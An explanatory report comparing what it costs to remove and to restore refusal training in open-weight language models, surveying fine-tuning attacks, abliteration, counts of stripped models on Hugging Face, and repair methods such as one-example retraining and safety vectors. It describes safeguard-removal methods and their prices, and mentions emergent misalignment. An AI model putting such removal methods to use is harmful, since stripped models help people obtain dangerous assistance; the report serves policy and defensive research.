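# Removing and restoring safeguards in open-weight AI models: the costs compared

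## What safeguards an open-weight model has, and who can change them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through the developer's own interface, so the developer can update it, restrict it, withdraw it and see who is using it. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for releases that include the training data and code, and most of the well-known models don't meet that standard.

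Developers train most open-weight models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have shown that someone who holds the weights can remove that training with little data and compute, and that someone who finds it damaged can often restore it with little of either. If the training is easy to restore, does that mean it is also easy to remove? Does either fact give a model's defenders an advantage over its attackers?

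Developers need to know what safeguards a model has, and who can change them, before they publish its weights, because no one can recall the weights afterwards. Legislators need to know too, as does anyone who runs a modified copy, including software developers, private companies and public bodies such as hospitals, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Two years later, US policymakers debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla also estimates that open models lag closed ones by a little over four months, so a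 capability that worries people in a closed model will probably be downloadable soon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and no one can reverse a release.

### Where the refusals come from

A language model is a network of small processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Everything the model does with a request, including refusing it, depends on these weights, so a person who can edit them can in principle change any behaviour.

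The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a model's weights are set in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights whenever its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse any requests. Post-training needs far less computation. The developer trains the model on chosen examples of good answers, or rewards answers that human raters prefer, and the model learns to refuse harmful requests, among other things.

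Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training comes after pretraining, and it mostly changes how the model responds to requests for hazardous knowledge without removing the knowledge itself. An attacker who removes the refusals can therefore get that knowledge without having to train it into the model. Data filtering is the exception, because the developer leaves hazardous material out of the pretraining text and an attacker has less to recover.

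Closed products usually also have filters outside the model that screen what the user types and what the model answers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave these filters out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI wrote together, still recommends publishing filters alongside the weights, because they prevent accidents and put off unskilled users. Only safeguards in the weights travel with the file. These include safety training and data filtering, since a model that never learned something lacks that knowledge on anyone's computer. The framework slightly overstates the case when it calls safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, since it also ranks data filtering among the most durable defences.

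### Five words for changing a model

Suppose that a hospital downloads an open-weight model to draft discharge letters.

- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. The hospital trains the model on two thousand of its old letters.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The hospital ends up with a small extra file that it loads on top of the model it downloaded.
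- Dealignment is any change to the weights that stops the safeguards working, on purpose or by accident. After the training, the hospital's model answers questions about poisoning people that it used to refuse.
- Realignment is further training or editing that restores the safeguards. The hospital's engineers train the model on examples of refusals until it turns those questions down again.
- Hardening, or tamper resistance, is work before release that makes later dealignment harder. The developer could have rehearsed this sort of fine-tuning in the laboratory and trained the model to keep refusing through it.

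The hospital did not intend to weaken the model's safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand such changes, calls this accidental tampering and distinguishes it from malicious tampering, which aims to produce a model that will help with harm. The technical operation can be much the same in both cases, but they differ in whether the person holding the weights would welcome a repair.

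### Three defenders

Researchers group defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes the first group as hardening the model during its original safety training, the second as steering the user's training run, for instance by filtering the data or mixing in safety examples, and the third as detecting and correcting the damage without retraining the model from scratch. *Surgery* (2026) uses the same division and describes the last group as returning a harmed model to a safe state. Each group needs someone in a position to apply it, and the literature can mislead readers on this point when they are considering open-weight models.

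The developer can protect the model once, before release. *Antibody* (2026) counts this as a computational advantage, because the developer doesn't have to repeat the computation each time someone fine-tunes the model.

The provider of a fine-tuning service has much more control. Customers upload examples, and the provider trains the model and runs the result on its own servers. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a provider who chooses the training method, may filter the customer's data and decides what goes live, while the customer controls only the uploaded data. Such a provider could repair every model after every job. Huang and colleagues say providers usually don't consider this because repeating the safety training for each request takes too much computation and may reduce the performance the customer wanted.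 The first reason depends on how much computation repair now takes.

A host or deployer, such as the hospital, runs a copy of the model for its own staff or for customers over a network. It can test that copy, repair it and put filters back around it. A download platform such as Hugging Face stores model files but does not necessarily run them, so it is not quite a host in this sense. The platform can delete a harmful model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for casual users. But it cannot change or delete copies that people have already saved.

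When an attacker fine-tunes the weights on their own machine, no service provider sees the training and no host tests the result. The only defences left are those the developer built in before release. Hossain and colleagues conclude that defences during and after fine-tuning are mainly for commercial services, because both require central control over the fine-tuning. This is right for the attacker's copy but too broad for open weights in general, since the hospital downloaded the same weights and wants its copy repaired. Realignment protects the users of a copy whose holder wants it safe but doesn't affect other copies, so it matters who changes the weights last.

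### What counts as a cost

Casper and colleagues concede that, with enough fine-tuning on enough data, people can undo the safeguards of any model. A defence can only make the job more onerous. So the useful question about a safeguard is how much it costs to remove, and researchers have answered it in at least six units:

- Examples: how many pieces of training data the job needs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an early attack that needed roughly one hundred.
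- Training steps: how many times the training process updates the weights. Researchers who test hardening often report their results this way.
- GPU-hours: one specialised chip working for one hour.
- Dollars: usually the rent for those chips. The same work cites the removal of safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of compute.
- Skill: what the person has to know. Tse and colleagues use four tiers, from ordinary users who never touch the weights, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors with resources like those of a model developer.
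- Lost utility: how much worse the model becomes at ordinary tasks, as standard benchmarks measure it.

These units do not convert neatly into one another. A hundred examples cost almost nothing if they already exist, but a good deal if a chemist has to write them. A training step takes more computation on a large model than on a small one. A figure in dollars leaves out the weeks a researcher spent finding a method that worked, and the skill required can drop sharply once someone automates the method. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that work that once took a senior data scientist now takes internet access and a laptop costing about $400. He was talking about abliteration, which suppresses a model's ability to refuse by editing its weights without any training. Hugging Face listed more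 than 6,000 models with this edit in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

How often the work must be repeated also matters. Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, after which an ordinary user only has to download it. A fine-tuning service that restores safeguards to its customers' models has to repeat the work for every job.

If lost utility is ignored, a failed attack can look like a success, because a model too damaged to be of use to anyone can still register as dangerous. Hossain and colleagues count a model as successfully tampered with only if it answers more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. In their main comparison, they allow a fall of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A similar problem arises in repair, where a model that refuses everything is safe but of no use to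 the hospital.

### Measuring what the money bought

A price means little without a measure of the result. The commonest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that a model can fail to refuse and still give no help. Their StrongREJECT score has a second AI model judge whether the response is a refusal, and rate from 1 to 5 how specific it is and how convincing. With r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s for specificity and c for convincingness, the score is

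(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a full one. Take an invented model whose safeguards someone has tried to remove, and put ten harmful requests to it:

| Number of responses | Refusal? | Specific | Convincing | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 3 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 2 | no | 5 | 5 | 1 |

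The model failed to refuse seven of ten requests, so its attack success rate is 70%. Its mean StrongREJECT score for the same ten responses is (0 + 0 + 1.5 + 2) / 10, or 0.35. A researcher who counts only responses scoring above 0.5 as successes would report a rate of 20%.

Real gaps between scoring methods can be wider. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of wording requests to get past refusals without changing the model's weights. One had a success rate of 96.0% when they searched the responses for stock phrases of refusal, but 2.7% when an AI judge applied the StrongREJECT instructions. Many of the supposed successes only restated the request. Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses and found that phrase-searching overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT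 judge was off by 0.01 on average. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Attack success rates should therefore be reported with the judge and the number of attempts, especially when the cost of removing safeguards in one paper is compared with the cost of restoring them in another.

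### Two claims in one question

The idea that safeguards that take few resources to remove also take few to restore contains two claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is that, for the same model and in the same unit, restoring the safeguards to their old level takes about as many resources as removing them did. The second is that someone who learns that a model's safeguards take few resources to restore can infer that they took few to remove, or the reverse.

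Whether removal and repair cost similar amounts is a separate question from whether one cost predicts the other. Suppose removal costs between $50 and $150 for each of twenty models, and repair does too, but the two costs are unrelated. The costs are similar, but knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. If repair instead always costs exactly a tenth of removal, the costs are far apart, but each predicts the other perfectly.

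The two claims also need different evidence. Measuring both costs in the same way on one model provides evidence about the first. The second requires comparing several models whose costs differ. Hardened models are the most informative, because their developers have deliberately tried to make safeguards more costly to remove. If hardening also raises the cost of restoring safeguards, the two costs move together. If restoring them still costs little, then a low restoration cost doesn't indicate a low removal cost.

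## Counting what it takes to remove safeguards

Since 2023, researchers have reported what it takes to remove safeguards by several methods: fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless ones, training by reward, and abliteration, which edits the model's weights without training. Few of them set out to measure the resources needed, so their figures are in whatever units each team recorded.

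### The first prices

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi and colleagues reported breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, and that fee to OpenAI's fine-tuning service included the use of OpenAI's hardware, which someone attacking an open-weight model would have to find for themselves.

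Other researchers soon showed that the weights of open models were about as easy to change. Yang and colleagues removed safeguards with about 100 harmful examples and reported that the models kept their other abilities. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA on several sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and theirs is the removal for under $200 that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), the resulting models refused about 1% of unsafe instructions, while the originals had refused all of them. Zhan and colleagues needed 340 examples to remove the safeguards of GPT-4, again through a fine-tuning service.

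### Prices since 2025

Models improved greatly over the next two years, but their refusals did not become much harder to remove. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 and three closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every harmful request and scored at most 6% for harmfulness on the StrongREJECT test. Afterwards, they all scored above 80%.

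The examples need not be harmful, as *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* reported in January 2026. The models tested include OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. A fine-tuning service that screens customers' data for harmful content may not flag such examples.

In February 2026 Microsoft reduced the number of examples to one. It trained 15 open-weight models, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, on a single prompt, and all 15 lost much of their safety behaviour. The prompt was mild and mentioned neither violence nor crime, yet GPT-OSS-20B, the model for which Microsoft published a breakdown, became less safe in every category of harm in the benchmark. Microsoft used a kind of reward-based training that developers normally use to make models behave better. This training works through the same prompt repeatedly, so it takes more computation than a single prompt might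 suggest.

Dollar figures for recent models come mostly from projects that had another aim. For *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), researchers weakened the refusals of two models to use them in a different experiment. This cost about $25 for Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, and about $9 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has nearly four times as many. In each case, more than half the money was spent on producing the training examples. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, applied one form of abliteration to 24 models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters, using about 600 GPU-hours in total. That averages 25 GPU-hours a model, although the largest presumably took far more than the smallest.

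The most detailed cost figures for a model near the frontier come from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic also removed most of the model's refusals, which took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). The refusal rate on clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no drop in performance on science questions. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so a second source is useful. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) offers a rough comparison. It found a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards stripped, whose maker advertised a refusal rate of 7.5%,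 within Anthropic's range.

An attacker would not always need the edit. In a separate simulated test, Anthropic's researchers got the unmodified GLM-5.3 to comply 64% of the time by giving it a false cover story, and the edit raised this to 100%. An attacker therefore gains less from spending money to remove a model's refusals when those refusals are already weak.

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used an automated tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes, without a research team or specialist hardware. Their article also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The edited model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. With the AI safety company Alice, the newspaper also tested a stripped copy of Google's Gemma 3, which responded to a question about a chemical attack and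 wrote code for stealing card details. The newspaper published no success rate and no check on whether the edited models had become worse at other things, so its test is good evidence of the time and skill needed to remove safeguards but weak evidence of the edited models' quality. Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

In the table, B stands for billions of parameters and T for trillions.

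| Year | Source | Model | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10 examples, under $0.20 | Safeguards broken |
| 2023 | Yang and colleagues | Open-weight chat models | About 100 examples | Safeguards removed, other abilities kept |
| 2023 | Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 (closed) | 340 examples | Safeguards removed |
| 2023 | Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 70B | Under $200 | Refusals down from about 100% to about 1% |
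| 2025 | Murphy and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 version, 70B | 3,000 examples | Harmfulness above 80% |
| 2026 | *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* | Several, including one of 20B | 1,000 harmless examples | Refusals removed |
| 2026 | Microsoft | 15 models, 7B to 20B | 1 prompt | Safety weakened in all 15 |
| 2026 | Financial Times, in The Irish Times | Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes | Answered questions it had refused |
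| 2026 | Hadetskyi and colleagues | 24 models, 0.6B to 1T | About 600 GPU-hours in total | Differed from model to model |
| 2026 | Anthropic, in Vonk | GLM-5.3 | 2,200 GPU-hours, about $4,400 | Refusals down from over 90% to 2–12% |
| 2026 | *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* | Gemma 4, 31B | About $25 | Refusals weakened |
| 2026 | *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* | GPT-OSS-120B | About $9 | Refusals weakened |

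The dollar figures run from 20 cents to $4,400, a range of more than 20,000 to one. Model size explains only part of this range, since the 120-billion-parameter model cost less than the one with 31 billion. Lermen and colleagues spent $200 in 2023 to nearly eliminate refusals in their model, while the 2026 researchers spent $9 and only needed to weaken them, so the difference in price doesn't show that removal has become twenty times cheaper. Even the highest price in the table is within the means of a small company or a determined individual, and it is tiny beside the cost of developing a leading model.

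### Costs that the prices leave out

Most of the published prices cover only the run that worked. Murphy and colleagues tried more than 30 versions of their attack. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 cost $4,400. Unusually, the company also estimated, in a footnote that Vonk cites, that a team that had done this before would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. On that estimate, nearly three-quarters of the money went on learning how to do it. A first attempt on an unfamiliar model will usually cost more than the published figure, though a team with practice may spend less.

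Skill has become much less of an obstacle. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs' survey of stripped models on Hugging Face, people who removed safeguards by editing weights had to understand a model's inner workings until November 2025. Then a developer released a tool that reduced the job to one command. People had published about 89 newly stripped models a month in the 22 months before this. In the following four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of publishers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool's developer told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of the model's release.

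Hardware is still an obstacle for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a thousand gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Hadetskyi and colleagues used a machine with eight data-centre chips and 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total. Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware. An attacker can rent it but has to pay for as long as the model runs, so using a very large model may cost more than removing its safeguards. Anthropic's figures imply a rent of about $2 per chip per hour. At that rate an eight-chip machine costs $384 a day, and running it for twelve days would cost more than Anthropic spent on removing the refusals.

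Damage to the model is harder to measure in dollars. Murphy and colleagues tried one version of R1 that looked better than the one they reported, with a harmfulness score above 93% and only 1.7% of requests refused. When they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. A stripped model may also answer more requests without becoming much more useful. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

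### Whether newer and larger models resist

If developers are getting better at building in refusals, those refusals should be harder to remove from newer models. The creator of a recent editing method says this is the case, and that older methods increasingly fail on newer models. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. He edited every model with the recent method and several older ones, under the same nominal search budget, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

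Whether newer releases resisted safeguard removal better than their predecessors depended on the pair compared. After the older kind of edit, newer releases retained between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. After the recent kind, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more. One edit left a Gemma 4 model refusing more than it had before. In the Gemma pair, the newer model's apparent resistance to the older methods came from requests for malicious code. On public sets of harmful requests, it retained less refusal than its predecessor.

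These results are some evidence that a removal attempt can fail, but not that newer models are safe from removal. Young stopped each search after a fixed number of trials, and an attacker who ran more trials might get further. He also ran the recent method only once on each model, and results varied between runs of the older methods. Only one of the increases, for the older methods on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, clearly exceeded that variation under both statistical assumptions he tried.

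Young's largest models had about 32 billion parameters, and evidence about much larger ones is thin. Edits at that scale can have uncertain results and can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Removal tools try to limit this damage by keeping the edited model similar to the original, but Young found that their measure of similarity did not reliably limit the loss of ability. However, Hadetskyi and colleagues edited Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, and the version of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic stripped of its safeguards did as well on science questions as the original. Anthropic's test can miss damage to other abilities, such as carrying out the long chains of steps that a cyberattack requires, but the result is some evidence against the idea that size alone protects a model. Young also cites a comparison of 24 open models in which the method of safety training and the model's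 architecture predicted how easily refusals could be removed, but size did not. A developer who wants to know what it takes to remove a new model's safeguards will have to measure it.

### Stripped copies already in circulation

For most users these costs don't matter, because someone else has already paid them. Estimates of how many stripped models are public vary with the method of counting:

- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.
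- Another study from 2025, which 10a Labs cites, counted 8,608, and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.
- 10a Labs itself counted 3,471 original stripped models published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of them that run on ordinary computers.
- Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models carrying tags that mark them as stripped, in July 2026.

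These counts used different methods, so they can't be read as a single trend. A search by tags misses untagged models, and a count that includes repackaged copies will exceed a count of originals. 10a Labs sorted its candidates with a language model and did not check the results against human judgement. Still, all the counts are in the thousands, and the two that tracked new uploads over time show steep growth.

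Download counts are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues give an average of 15,461 per model, but the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million, so a typical stripped model has far fewer than the average. The developer of the automated tool told the Financial Times that models made with it had passed 13 million downloads. These figures count downloads rather than users, and many of the models are small. About two-fifths of the entries in the 10a Labs survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, making them small enough to run on a laptop but far less capable than the best open models.

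10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a model stripped of its safeguards. It classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The other three-quarters could also serve harmless purposes.

Removal is also a paid service. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a version of an open-weight model without its safeguards and sells access to it online, charging by the amount of text. Customers don't need the skill to edit a model or the hardware to run one, which removes the main remaining obstacle for large models.

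10a Labs reports that Hugging Face has removed one account that had published 936 repackaged models, but that copies still circulate elsewhere. The platform's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, but a model that will answer anything may not have been designed for either purpose. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 derivative that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, while other models with their safeguards removed by the same maker stayed up.

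### Losing safeguards by accident

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters can lose the model's safeguards without paying anything extra. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on ordinary, harmless instructions partly removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model. Lyu and colleagues saw the same effect after training a Llama 2 model on primary-school maths problems.

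Fraser and colleagues measured how large and consistent the effect is. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two widely used collections of general questions and answers, from which earlier researchers had removed anything related to safety. Each training set had 14,624 examples. The team repeated every training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

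Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. Results varied most for a Llama model after four training passes, which fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one random seed and 82% with another. That gap, about 40 of the 440 requests, came from chance alone. Both figures are levels after training, not increases, and they include some answers that the researchers judged harmless on reading them. Still, a model that fulfils three-quarters of unsafe requests has lost most of its safeguards, even though nobody had tried to remove them.

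The team then had the Llama model write its own answers to the same questions, and trained it on those. This did much less harm, and after one pass through one of the two collections the model was slightly safer than before. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from what is new in the training data rather than from retraining itself. This is a problem for the hospital, which is fine-tuning the model to teach it something new.

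The variation between seeds also makes the costs in the table less certain. Many researchers train and test a model only once because repeating the work is expensive. If results can vary by nine percentage points between seeds, a small difference between two removal methods, or between a removal and a repair, may be due to chance.

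## Counting what it takes to restore safeguards

The smallest published repair for a model that has lost its safeguards uses one training example and about a minute of computing time. Other repairs change the weights by arithmetic, without training. These methods restore refusals. Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. This appears easy to reverse too, but a repaired model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a request resembles the bad training data.

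### Repair with one example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, damaged several models by fine-tuning them, then trained each one on a single harmful question paired with a refusal. To find a good example, they collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had Llama 2 write a refusal to each. They then searched for the example that made this sum as small as possible, leaving aside a small term that keeps the search stable:

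(distance from the original model on harmful requests) + (distance from the fine-tuned model on task requests)

Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for the next word differ and is zero when they are identical. A repaired model scores well if it responds to harmful requests like the original model and performs its new task like the fine-tuned one. The search is slow in principle, because evaluating candidate training data requires working out how the model would turn out after training on it.

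The search selected a question about bypassing a system's security checks, paired with a short refusal. The team used this example on all their open-weight models, so someone repairing a model later could presumably reuse it and skip the search. The choice of example matters, however. One Llama 2 model with damaged safeguards answered 95.2% of harmful requests. Repairing it with any one of three broadly worded refusals cut that to 0.3% or less, but using a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

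The table gives attack success rates on 330 harmful requests. The damage came from fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Before damage | After damage | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair returned each model to roughly its original level of safety, or slightly above it. For Mistral that level isn't very safe, since the repaired model still answered about one harmful request in six. The repair worked almost equally well whether 500 or 1,000 harmful examples had been used to remove the safeguards. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes over the example. Adding more refusals to the repair improved safety only a little and made the models noticeably worse at their tasks.

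Zhang and colleagues measured the computing time on a Llama 2 7B model that they had fine-tuned to write database queries. This harmless training had raised the model's attack success rate from 0% to 15.4%. The one-example repair took 0.02 GPU-hours, or just over a minute, and brought the rate back to 0% without lowering the model's score on queries. The seven earlier methods they compared took between 0.04 and 2.45 GPU-hours, but five of them are not repairs because they act before or during fine-tuning. Of the two that work afterwards, one took 0.04 GPU-hours and left the attack success rate at 10.8%, while the other took 1.33 GPU-hours and left it at 2.1%.

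At the $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3, the one-example repair costs about 4 cents and the slower of the other two about $2.66. The difference is trivial for a hospital with one model, but not for a fine-tuning service. Repairing 10,000 models of this size would take about 200 GPU-hours with the one-example repair and 13,300 with the slower method. In 2024 Huang and colleagues reported that providers usually ruled out repairing every customer's model because of the computation required, a reason that looks weak if each repair takes a minute.

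Zhang and colleagues tried to sabotage the repair in advance by putting the repair question into the harmful training data with a harmful answer. The repair still lowered Llama 3's score from 95.8% to 0.0%. But they reported no attempt to fine-tune the repaired models a second time or to get around their refusals with clever wording, and they left attackers who adapt to the repair for future work. The 0.0% is therefore a score on a fixed list of requests, and even on that list, no failures in 330 attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. They measured usefulness with task scores and general benchmarks, which would not necessarily show whether a repaired model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

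### Repairs without training

A repairer can also change the weights directly. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced a method called RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the damaged model. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model until it was unsafe, then subtracted the unsafe copy's weights from the original's. The difference shows roughly which way each weight has to move to make the model safer. The repair is then

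repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + 0.5 × (original weights − unsafe copy's weights)

Suppose one weight is 0.80 in the original model and 0.60 in the unsafe copy, and a hospital's training has moved it to 0.71. The repair adds half the difference between the original and the unsafe copy, or 0.10, which gives 0.81. It repeats this calculation for every weight in the model.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning it for Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, programming and maths. Averaged over three sets of harmful questions, the repair cut the share of unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models given LoRA-type fine-tuning, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models that were fine-tuned in full. On 550 questions that they wrote themselves, the repaired LoRA models still gave unsafe answers 12.2% of the time. The arithmetic takes almost no computation, but someone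 must first make an unsafe version of the model. The same vector can then be used on every model fine-tuned from the same original in the same way.

Two methods from November 2026 also use information from the original model. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists separately for many harmful and many harmless requests, and the difference between the two averages gives a "direction" associated with refusing. Abliteration suppresses this direction, while the two new methods strengthen it.

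Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, calculated the direction once for each family of models and stored it as a small adapter file. Anyone with a model fine-tuned from the same original can attach the file and remove it again. For models with one or two billion parameters, the calculation took a minute or two on a single chip. Han and Takahashi tested the adapter and RESTA on the same public models, which other people had already modified. The table gives average scores for eight versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is better.

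| Measure | Original | Modified | Modified, with RESTA | Modified, with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not complying with harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Not assisting cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 27.9 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Average of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Both repairs recovered a little over half of the average loss, but three of the eight models got worse overall with the adapter. Neither repair restored general ability, which is unsurprising because a refusal direction would not bring back lost knowledge. On four versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adapter raised the score for harmful requests from 52.7 to 58.3, above the original's 55.0. But the score for answering harmless requests fell from 41.1 to 33.5, leaving the overall average slightly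 lower than before the repair. In the larger models, the adapter also tended to help less when someone had deliberately removed the model's refusals.

These numbers are rough because Han and Takahashi used three AI judges, which all agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 scored answers. Using only one judge could change whether safety seemed to rise or fall. They didn't test the adapter against attackers who tailor their attacks to it or who can edit the weights. They also warn that someone could use the same files to weaken a model's refusals, and they plan to release the files in stages.

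*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the side effects by changing only the part of the weights that is most active on harmful requests. The edit pushes the model towards refusing, and the push is stronger the more the model's internal activity resembles its activity on harmful requests, so an ordinary request should produce almost no push. In a test with 1,000 harmless instructions, the share that the models wrongly refused rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, while five other methods of repair or steering raised it by between 7.5 and 94 points on average.

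How much the repair improved safety depended on the model. A Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on financial data answered 71.8% of harmful requests about finance before the repair and 7.0% afterwards. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned for finance went from 8.5% to 7.1%. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Chhabra and colleagues attacked the repaired models, using automated searches for wordings that get past refusals. The repair cut one search's success rate from 66% to 1% on the Gemma finance model, but only from 62% to 47% on the Llama one. Nobody in these experiments fine-tuned a repaired model again.

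The method needs the original model. On a medical version of Llama 2, a simpler form of the edit cut the success rate of the same search from 31% to 4% when it used the original's refusal direction, but only to 25% when it used the damaged model's own. The original of an open-weight model is usually still available to download, so it is easy to get if the holder of a copy knows which model it came from. The method also needs some adjustment for each model. It was tested on five medical, legal or financial models, none of which had been deliberately stripped of its safeguards.

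### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

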